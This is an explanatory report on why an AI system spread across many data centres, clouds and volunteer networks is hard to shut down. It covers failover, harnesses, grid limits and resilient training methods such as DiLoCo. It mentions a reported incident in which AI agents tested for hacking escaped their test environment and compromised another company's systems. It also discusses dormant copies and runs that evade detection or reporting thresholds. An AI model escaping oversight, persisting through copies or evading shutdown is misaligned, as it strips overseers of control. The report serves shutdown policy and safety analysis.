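# Distributed and centralised data centres and the problem of shutting down a harmful AI system

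## What it means to stop an AI system that runs in several places

Companies train and run large AI systems in data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of computers. Each site has its own power supply, cooling and network links. Operators state a site's size as the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). One AI system often runs at several sites at once, in part because companies struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Lawmakers in Europe, Korea and the United States want people to be able to switch a system off in an emergency, and politicians now use the engineering term "kill switch". If a harmful system runs at ten sites, what has to happen for it to stop?

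### What a running system needs

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, in which specialised chips process large amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model does its tasks well. Each time the finished model answers a request or takes a step in a task, chips calculate an output from the request and the weights. Engineers call this inference, or serving. "Compute" means both the chips and the processing they do. Training takes a great deal of compute at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 MW, which would supply about 80,000 households. Harm to outsiders mostly comes from inference, since that is when a model's output reaches people and other computers.

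An AI system needs chips, weights, electricity and a network to keep running, and some of these are much easier to take away than others. Chips are expensive and bulky in the numbers required, and they sit in buildings that somebody owns. Weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A site without network links cannot serve users or let a model act on other computers, though its chips can keep calculating.

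Cutting a data centre's grid connection does not stop the computers inside until the backup power from its batteries and generators runs out or someone disables it too. On 10 July 2024, lightning in Northern Virginia caused a grid fault that lasted less than a tenth of a second. Protective equipment at dozens of data centres treated the voltage dip as an outage and switched the computers to backup power. This removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory.

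*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an advanced AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The last two are presumably included because hardware wears out and has to be replaced. For a stop that has to work within hours or days, it is enough to consider the first three.

A model by itself only produces output. Another program, often called a harness, holds the passwords, sends the model requests and carries out the actions it proposes, such as opening files or sending emails. Together they make up an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little human involvement. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds this somewhat reassuring because the harness is conventional software that conventional measures can halt, such as revoking a password or closing an account. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor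 at the University of Florida, is less optimistic in the news report *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. He points out that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if one becomes unavailable. Both can be right, because Perez's remedy works where someone knows which accounts the harness uses and has authority over them, while Nguyen describes a harness that nobody has located.

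### Four meanings of "stop"

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University, objects to the "kill switch" image because it presents stopping as a single act that turns a machine off. When a system runs at several sites, people use "stopping" to mean at least four different results.

In the most limited sense, stopping an AI system means ending a running process, which is one instance of a program on particular machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this could be "trivially easy" inside one building, by pulling a plug or blocking the internet connection.

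A model may keep running for its owner after users lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It still had the weights, and it brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July after training a filter against the misuse that the government had pointed to. Access can also be restricted by degrees. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in service, distinguishes slowing requests, suspending one customer, retiring a model version and terminating the whole platform.

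Stopping an AI system may also mean shutting down every copy of it. A popular model runs as many identical copies because one group of chips can serve only so many users. Shutting them all down requires a complete list of where they are, including any copies that the developer did not start, such as those run from stolen or published weights.

Stopping a system in the most demanding sense means that no person or automatic process can start it again. This requires deleting the weights, locking them away, or denying chips to whoever still has them. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident in progress, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before the emergency measures end. A contained system may still exist, so if the authorities restore power and networks before they have dealt with it, they face the same threat again.

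Strictly, "shutdown" means that every running copy ends and none can restart. A partial shutdown ends only some copies. Legislation uses the term more loosely. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to "stop inference", "terminate user access", suspend particular accounts and "shut down" the technology. It lists these as separate abilities but does not define "shut down". It would also require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights, because investigators would need them. A company that complied in full would therefore still have what it needed to restart the system, though it would not be permitted to do so.

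A hypothetical case shows how much these results can differ. Suppose a company runs 40 copies of one model at each of ten sites. It manages them through a control plane, the software an operator uses to start, stop and move work on its machines, and has set it to keep 400 copies running. Agents built on the model begin to delete customers' files. An engineer at one site shuts down all 40 copies there. A few minutes later the control plane detects that only 360 copies are running and starts 40 more on spare machines at the other nine sites. Engineers call this automatic transfer failover, and they build it in so that customers keep their service when something like a burst pipe shuts down one site.

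Now the company's managers change the instruction from 400 to zero. That one command ends every copy the control plane manages, at all ten sites. But the weights are still in storage, so a colleague who thinks the alarm is false can load them again, as can a forgotten script for recovering from power cuts. If an employee has already copied the weights to rented machines elsewhere, the command doesn't reach those machines.

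An AI system that runs in several places can be hard to stop even if the model doesn't resist. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that software engineers regard any "single point of failure" as a devastating criticism of a design, and that they plan explicitly for someone pulling the power supply. Anyone who wants to stop the system therefore has to defeat a protection against accidents, and in most companies the people who can do so are the ones who set it up.

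### Location and control

In the invented case, ten sites obeyed one instruction. This describes how the sites were controlled, and it would have been just as true of one site or fifty. Kryś and colleagues classify AI training by both how many places the compute is in and how many parties contribute to it.

| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3 | Distributed: GPT-4.5 |
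| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised: no known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, all under its control, but has not published how far apart they are. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips supplied by contributors on different continents and linked over ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for distant sites under a central coordinator and "decentralised" for contributions from a community without one. They report that no training method had become fully decentralised by 2025, so even INTELLECT-1 is close to decentralised but not fully so.

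The scheme describes training, but the same two questions apply to a model in use, and the answers can differ between the two stages. A developer may train a model at a single site and then publish its weights, after which thousands of strangers can run copies that the developer cannot recall. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, a news report, lists such models among the obstacles to any shutdown rule. But Kryś and colleagues note that running a powerful open model at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters and cost more than most people can pay. An authority can therefore intervene at those clusters even when the developer has no way to stop the model.

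"One party" can also be several companies. The developer makes the model, the deployer builds it into a product, and the operator runs the data centre. For example, Google's cloud platform offers Claude models made by Anthropic, and *Beyond Training* describes special procedures for revoking access to some of them there. A bank that built a product on one of these models would be a third company in the chain. The bank can switch off its own product, Google can end what runs on its machines, and Anthropic can act on the copies it serves itself, but none of the three can necessarily stop everything.

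An AI system can be outside someone's control for reasons unrelated to distance. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports on an interview in which Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that AI systems can run on computing power "that you don't control", outside US jurisdiction. That would include computing power in a single foreign data centre.

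### When someone would want a stop

How thorough a stop must be depends on what has gone wrong. In a malfunction, the system does something that neither its developers nor its users want, such as deleting the wrong file because it has the wrong path. Ending the process may be enough if failover does not start the same fault elsewhere. In misuse, the system works properly for people with bad aims, such as attackers looking for weaknesses in other people's software. Suspending their accounts stops them if they depend on the developer's service, but not if they have their own copy of the model's weights.

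In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects the danger. In these situations only a full shutdown gives much assurance, because a system that works against its overseers might leave dormant copies on other machines, as Gruetzemacher suggests.

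Gruetzemacher uses a different definition, from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control must be impossible or extremely costly to regain. The House bill's definition is much wider and covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, as long as this happens outside structured testing. Whether an incident in July 2026 qualifies depends on the definition. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez writes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Oversight had failed, which meets the first half of RAND's definition. The incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because control was regained without extreme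 cost. The bill's definition could be argued either way, since the agents were being tested but had left the test environment.

### The claim about geography

Public discussion often treats the number of sites as the main difficulty. The first obstacle to a kill switch listed by The Indian Express (2026) is that the infrastructure is in data centres around the world, with backup systems that save the work during an outage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that companies can turn off individual servers but have no single switch for all of them. The claim is that geographic spread makes a unified shutdown harder, meaning one that takes effect at every site and leaves no copy able to restart.

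Running an AI system at several sites plausibly makes it harder to stop, because someone must find and keep track of each site and then spend effort disabling it (*Can't we just unplug it?*). According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a shutdown depends on recognising the danger in time, confining the system to components within reach, and interrupting it without causing something worse. Adding sites clearly makes it harder to keep every component within reach, but it does less to hide the danger.

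Kryś and colleagues, however, worry about a missing off-switch in decentralised systems, which have no coordinator, and do not extend that worry to a company with many data centres. Any test of the claim therefore needs to separate the number of sites from the number of parties. Grok 3 and INTELLECT-1 differ in both, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes INTELLECT-1 harder to stop. Comparing a company with one site to the same company with ten would isolate the effect of geography.

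## Why AI computing is being spread over more sites

The main reason for a company to train AI across distant sites is a shortage of electricity in any single place. If it could get all the power it wanted in one place, it would have good reasons to build there. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, gives several: links between distant sites can fail, each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and future training methods may need faster communication than long cables allow. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site, and to train across distant sites only when they have no alternative.

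### How electricity limits a site

The largest AI campuses now need as much electricity as a city. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three AI data centres that had the capacity to draw more than that by November 2026. Few places can supply that much power to one customer. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, but that 5 GW would "take some work".

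Delivering power to a single large site is difficult, as well as generating it. The highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, and a large cluster of chips can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts, which the rest of the grid has to absorb. A utility that builds new lines for one customer also takes a financial risk, since the customer may go bankrupt or need less power than it promised. Epoch AI suggests that utilities may therefore prefer several smaller data centres in different regions, because they could more easily replace a customer that dropped out.

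Connecting a large site to the grid also takes a long time, because the grid operator must first check that nearby lines and power stations can supply it. Epoch AI puts the processing time for a request of 200 MW or more at over 55 months. Construction is much faster, with the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company in a hurry will therefore look for places where the grid already has spare capacity.

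The electricity grid has spare capacity, but it is spread over many places. Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle for the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose work Epoch AI cites, found that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if these reduced their use for about 22 hours a year. But the spare capacity near a single power station is typically a few hundred megawatts, which favours several medium-sized sites over one huge one.

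By August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had connection requests from more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of over 474 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. About 90% of the projects were data centres. The most the grid has ever had to supply at once is a little over 90 GW. Governor Greg Abbott responded on 3 August by ordering an audit of every data centre project in the queue. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes the order as an immediate pause on approvals.

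Developers will never build much of what is in that queue. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it provisionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier, and it excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from the first group it would study. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". The 474 GW figure is therefore a poor guide to future demand, although it is good evidence of congestion.

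The Texas pause also leaves out data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power, and those in parts of Texas on other grids, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT stopped approving connections only for data centres of 75 MW or more. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes a separate collection of information on water use, ownership and community effects, which starts at 25 MW. A 20 MW site is below both thresholds. It is also exempt from Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025 under which customers of 75 MW or more have duties to disclose information and curtail their electricity use, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

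These rules give developers a reason to build small, but developers could equally move to another state or generate their own power. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, and the audit reports were due on 10 December.

Governments can also refuse a site that has enough electricity. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that Abbott extended his intervention to state environmental permits on 21 September. The state agency did not resume issuing them until mid-November. A few days before Abbott's order, the board of Loudoun County in Northern Virginia had voted to pause new data centre applications. Such local resistance pushes projects elsewhere, but it is less clear whether it makes them smaller, because a developer may take the same large campus to a more willing county.

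A company can avoid the grid queue by building its own power supply, as xAI did for the first stage of its Colossus campus in Memphis. This lets the company keep its computing in one place instead of spreading it over several sites. It is hard to do at large scale because gigawatts of gas generation need a major pipeline, and in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre planned with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Plans have since grown. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals of 2025 were campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own supply. Uptime sells research and certification to the data-centre industry and was counting announcements, so its report shows what developers hope to build. If they succeed, grid operators will not be able to shut those campuses down by cutting their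 power.

### A training run on 23 sites

If trends continue, the largest training runs will need about 10 GW by the end of the decade. Epoch AI examined whether a company could get that much power by combining several sites. It chose 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, that stand idle for much of the year and have roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. In this hypothetical design, the company builds a data centre near each power station and connects them with 4,800 km of its own fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI calls this decentralised training, but under Kryś and colleagues' definitions it is distributed, because one company would coordinate all 23 sites.

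Each site would hold a copy of the model. In each training step, the sites would divide a batch of data among themselves and calculate how the weights should change. They would then have to combine their results before any of them could start the next batch. If this exchange were slow, chips worth billions of dollars would sit idle.

The study assumes a model with 72 trillion weights, which the company trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further brings little benefit. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run has about 1.8 million batches, which leaves a little under 5 seconds for each. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must complete the exchange for each batch in less than a quarter of a second.

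The time for one exchange depends on the distance and the amount of data. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. The results for 72 trillion weights, at 16 bits each, total about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link carrying 6 petabits per second would send them in about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange would therefore take just under 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit, so training would take at most five extra days.

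A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, which would be about $90 billion. The racks of chips inside them would cost another $150 billion.

This is strong evidence that distance need not stop a company from training one model at many sites. The assumptions also describe a hard case, the kind of training that needs the most communication. Developers now spend much of their compute on kinds that are easier to divide.

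The study makes a weaker case that the electricity would be available. The plan needs practically all of the 10,031 MW that the 23 power stations have to spare, and Epoch AI concedes that these particular stations are unlikely to supply so much. Stations that are idle on average are still busy when regional demand peaks, and the data centres would then have to slow down or find power elsewhere. Permits for a cable across several states would complicate the plan further.

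Some companies already train AI models at more than one location. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres. He thinks this suggests Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across multiple data centres, although such cables can also carry ordinary cloud traffic.

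Epoch AI expects that a network of more than 10 GW would still use large sites, of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It sees little advantage in very small sites "except perhaps for concealing them".

### Serving from small sites

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to divide between sites than training one. Each copy of the model handles its own requests and needs far fewer chips than a training run, so a company can put copies at different sites without a fast link between them. This is why the proposals for very small data centres concern inference.

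In February 2026 EPRI, a research institute that works for electricity companies, announced a project with the chip maker Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data-centre builder InfraPartners. They want to put data centres of 5 to 20 MW at or near substations (where high-voltage lines feed the local network) that have spare capacity. IEEE Spectrum's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026) describes a pilot of about 25 sites across five US utilities, which the partners would operate together. When demand at one substation gets too high, they would move the computing to another. Nvidia and EPRI estimate that this will be necessary about 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year.

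These forecasts come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, the other two companies deal in land and buildings, and utilities would gain customers for equipment they have already paid for. The partners aimed to begin construction by the end of 2026, so there are no results yet. Even if they finish all 25 sites, the combined capacity will be 125 to 500 MW, at most about half that of one of today's largest campuses.

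EPRI also lists being closer to users as an advantage, because data would travel a shorter distance. The gain is minor for chatbots. Epoch AI calculates that a network like its 23 sites would save users about 25 milliseconds at best, while current models often take seconds to begin an answer. A shorter delay could matter more for equipment that has to react immediately. But the main attraction seems to be power. One of the people behind the project told IEEE Spectrum that the chance to compute wherever power is available is "really driving the push" for smaller sites.

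Some models can run without a data centre. *Do we really need big data centers for AI?* (2025), from the Swiss university EPFL, describes Anyway Systems, software that EPFL researchers developed and turned into a start-up. It lets ordinary computers on an office network jointly run a model too large for any one of them. According to EPFL, four machines with one standard graphics chip each, at about 2,300 Swiss francs apiece, can run an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The usual alternative is a specialised rack costing around 100,000 francs. EPFL reports that answers arrive a little more slowly but are just as accurate.

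The university is promoting its own spin-off, and companies testing the software had not yet judged its speed and quality. The set-up serves one organisation rather than millions of users, and it requires a model whose weights anyone can download. The software's ability to adapt when a machine fails or leaves the network matters more for a shutdown, because unplugging one of the office computers might only make the model slower.

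Serving is the part of AI computing most able to move to small sites, so its share of the total matters. EPFL cites an estimate that serving makes up 80 to 90% of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that serving took up roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, with research and training taking up the rest. Both figures could be right, because most organisations that use AI train few models or none. However, a company can serve models from a large campus as well as from a small one.

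### Large campuses are growing too

The largest AI campuses are still growing, which suggests that electricity supply is not forcing companies into ever smaller sites. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

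The five largest sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, are all in the United States. The capacities below cover computing hardware but not cooling.

| Site | Owner | Users | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
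| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 |

SpaceXAI is the company formerly called xAI. The order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, and Epoch estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and four others should pass 1,500 MW by then. The builder Crusoe claims that a campus it is constructing in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 GW, though it has an interest in saying so. A campus of that size would make Epoch's network of 23 sites unnecessary.

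Companies are using more sites because their total demand for computing is growing faster than their largest campuses. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. The most powerful site in the world that month had the equivalent of about 470,000, just over a quarter as many, so OpenAI would have needed several sites even if it had rented all of that one.

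The evidence that AI computing is moving to more sites is stronger than the evidence that it is moving to smaller ones. Training is moving to larger campuses, and sometimes to several of them at once. The case for sites of 5 to 20 MW applies to serving models, and so far it rests on plans and pilots. Epoch AI's data could miss an early move toward smaller sites, though, because Epoch mostly includes sites that will reach about 100 MW and has more trouble finding smaller ones. In September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

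### Who owns the machines

Ownership has become more concentrated while the number of sites has grown. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not capture every owner, but the rise fits a longer trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China.

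The remaining 29% is still a great deal of compute. Much of it belongs to newer cloud companies, of which Epoch AI counts at least several dozen. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-known developers don't use most of the world's chips, although their share is growing. If someone copied a model's weights, many machines outside the developer's control could run the model.

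Volunteers can train AI models by pooling their chips over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that these training runs are growing about twentyfold a year, but that the volunteers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six large sites, of which three belong to Amazon, two to SpaceXAI and one to Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. An authority that wanted to cut the power at all six would have to deal with three owners.

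## How one AI system runs across several sites

If an authority cut the power at only one of a company's sites, the effect on the AI system would depend on how the sites divide the work. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so the loss of one can hold up the rest. Some training methods require far less exchange, and the newest of these let training continue when a whole site drops out. Sites that serve a finished model depend very little on each other.

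### Training in lockstep

The standard way to train one model at several sites is data parallelism, which Epoch AI's 23-site design uses. Each site has a copy of the model and uses its share of each batch of training data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. The sites average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Engineers call this synchronous training because the sites update their copies together.

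Google has trained several of its leading models this way. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on chips in more than one data centre. The model is too large for one chip, so Google divided each copy among many chips close together and used data parallelism between these groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training on groups of 8,960 chips, again in several data centres. Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as multi-site models.

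In synchronous training, each site depends on all the others. If one loses power, the rest finish their step and then wait for its gradient. Developers have worked hard to shorten these waits, because chips fail often in large runs. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept spare chips ready and stored extra copies of the run's current state in memory, so that it could resume quickly from an intact copy. Newer "elastic" software can continue without the missing machines. Switching off one site may therefore only pause the run.

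### Exchanging results less often

The traffic between sites depends on how often they exchange results. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes. Each site then has to send 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, at every exchange. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, each site needs a connection of 160 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to send its results. If they exchange results only once every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same amount of data. The average falls to 0.32 Gbit/s, which is less than many household fibre connections can carry.

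Epoch AI's 10 GW design uses a very fast network to handle the exchanges between sites. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", instead makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site trains alone for a few hundred steps before the sites exchange updates.

A round of DiLoCo begins with the same shared weights, θ, at each of k sites. Every site takes H training steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights, which are θ₁ at the first site, θ₂ at the second, and so on. Each site then sends the difference between the shared weights and its own. The average of these differences is

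Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

and in the simplest version the new shared weights are

θ′ = θ − αΔ

where α determines how far the shared weights move. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. With α = 1, the new shared weight is 0.92, which is just the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one, because plain averaging produced worse models. All sites then receive the new weights and begin another round.

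In the main experiment, eight workers (groups of chips that could be at different sites) trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged results every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), slightly better than the 15.30 of synchronous training with the same compute. A run that used the same compute for eight times as many small steps did better still, reaching 14.72, but took eight times as long. Using more than eight workers brought little further benefit.

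Douillard and colleagues also tested what happens when workers disappear. When they randomly discarded half of the updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even though each worker was training on a different kind of text. In another test, going from eight workers to four halfway through the run gave about the same result as going from four to eight, so the timing of the compute made little difference if the total was the same. An operator who loses a site partway through a run would therefore lose that site's share of the remaining compute, but probably not much else.

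These models were very small, with at most 400 million weights, when the leading ones were about a thousand times larger. With the original method, as in synchronous training, every site still had to wait for the others at the end of a round, and the sites sent their data in one burst. In the example above, a link of 0.32 Gbit/s would need the full 5,000 seconds to send an update, leaving the chips idle. A 10 Gbit/s link would need 160 seconds, or about 3% of the total time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids the burst by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues.

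A training run is harder to recognise from its network traffic when its sites exchange data only rarely. According to Kryś and colleagues, rare exchanges also make it easier to split a run among several cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold.

### Training that continues without a site

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the wait. They divide the chips into groups called learners, each with a complete copy of the model, and connect them to a central program called the syncer. The syncer regularly collects one fragment of the weights from the learners, combines their versions and sends the result back. It needs responses from only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. It then uses time that would otherwise be idle to wait briefly for others. All the learners keep training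 throughout.

If a learner drops out, the syncer leaves it out of the average and continues. A learner that returns after a short interruption carries on with its slightly outdated weights until new fragments arrive. After a long interruption, it first copies the current weights from another learner. An operator can also use this procedure to add learners during a run, so spare machines elsewhere could replace a site that someone had switched off.

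The researchers simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. The cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work with elastic synchronous training and 88% with eight learners, at least one of which was almost always training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with 27% for conventional training. The 27% matches the paper's result for software that cannot continue on fewer chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison. The announcement also reports that training continued after entire learners were lost, which is closer to a site shutdown than individual chip failures are.

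The team simulated the failures, but it also trained a model with 12 billion weights across real distances. It placed eight learners in four regions of the United States and connected them at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as with all eight in one data centre. Synchronous training over the same connections was more than 20 times slower, though the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

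Models trained with the new method were about as good as conventional ones at the sizes the team compared, up to 9 billion weights. At that size, they averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for conventional models, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. Google's leading models are presumably much larger, and Douillard describes the method as one of several that the company is exploring for future systems. As of 2026, there is good evidence that large developers train leading models at several sites, but the evidence that such a run could lose a site without pausing comes from smaller models.

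Decoupled DiLoCo makes the learners independent of each other, but they still depend on the operator. A Google program called Pathways assigns machines to all the learners and to the syncer, so Google could presumably use it to end the whole run. If only the syncer were stopped, the learners would continue to train their own copies without combining them, because in the published algorithm they never wait for the syncer. Every learner also holds the full set of weights, so a single surviving site would be enough to resume the run later.

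### Training by strangers over the internet

Similar methods allow people who don't know each other to train a model together. INTELLECT-1, the decentralised model from 2024, has 10 billion weights. Its contributors supplied at most 112 chips at a time. In each round, they trained for about 38 minutes and then spent more than 8 minutes exchanging results. Prime Intellect had to approve each contributor in advance.

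*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such training run so far. The model had 72 billion weights, and contributors did not need approval to take part. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then compressed their updates to less than 1% of the original size before exchanging them. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing for roughly 94% of the time.

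The table compares decentralised models with K2 from the LLM360 project and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which were each trained by a single organisation in its own cluster. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Training hardware | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
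|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1.0 | Contributors online | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | Contributors online | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | Contributors online | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 | 1.4 | Central cluster | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 | 2.0 | Central cluster | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is much better than the earlier decentralised models and roughly matches the two centralised ones. The comparison comes from the team that built it, most of whom work for Covenant AI, and the models differ in training data as well as hardware. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a decentralised run in 2026 could match a centralised model about three years old, but that is still far behind the current leaders.

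The run also used little hardware. It accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round, which means about 160 B200 chips if each brought the minimum. The B200 is faster than the H100, but 160 of them would still have far less computing power than the largest data centre, which has the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s.

Participants came and went throughout the run. At least 70 took part. An average of 24.4 submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from an average of 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues kept more participants active than they needed, and rewarded them for their work, so that others could quickly replace anyone who left. When participation was lower than expected, they extended the training schedule. Switching off one participant's machines would have had very little effect on the training.

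### Serving from several sites

Serving a model is simpler than training one, because each site runs complete copies of the finished model and the sites have nothing to average. A program called a load balancer receives requests from users and passes each one to a copy that has capacity for it. It also sends frequent test messages to every site. If a site fails to answer several in a row, the load balancer sends requests only to the other sites.

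Users lose any answers the failed site was generating, but their software can usually resend the request. Conversations often survive because the software sends the earlier messages with each new one. An AI agent can survive in a similar way because its harness, the program that carries out the model's actions, keeps a record of what the agent has done. If the harness runs on a machine somewhere else, it can repeat the failed request, get an answer from a copy of the model at another site and carry on. Cutting the power at the site serving a harmful agent might therefore delay the agent by only a few seconds.

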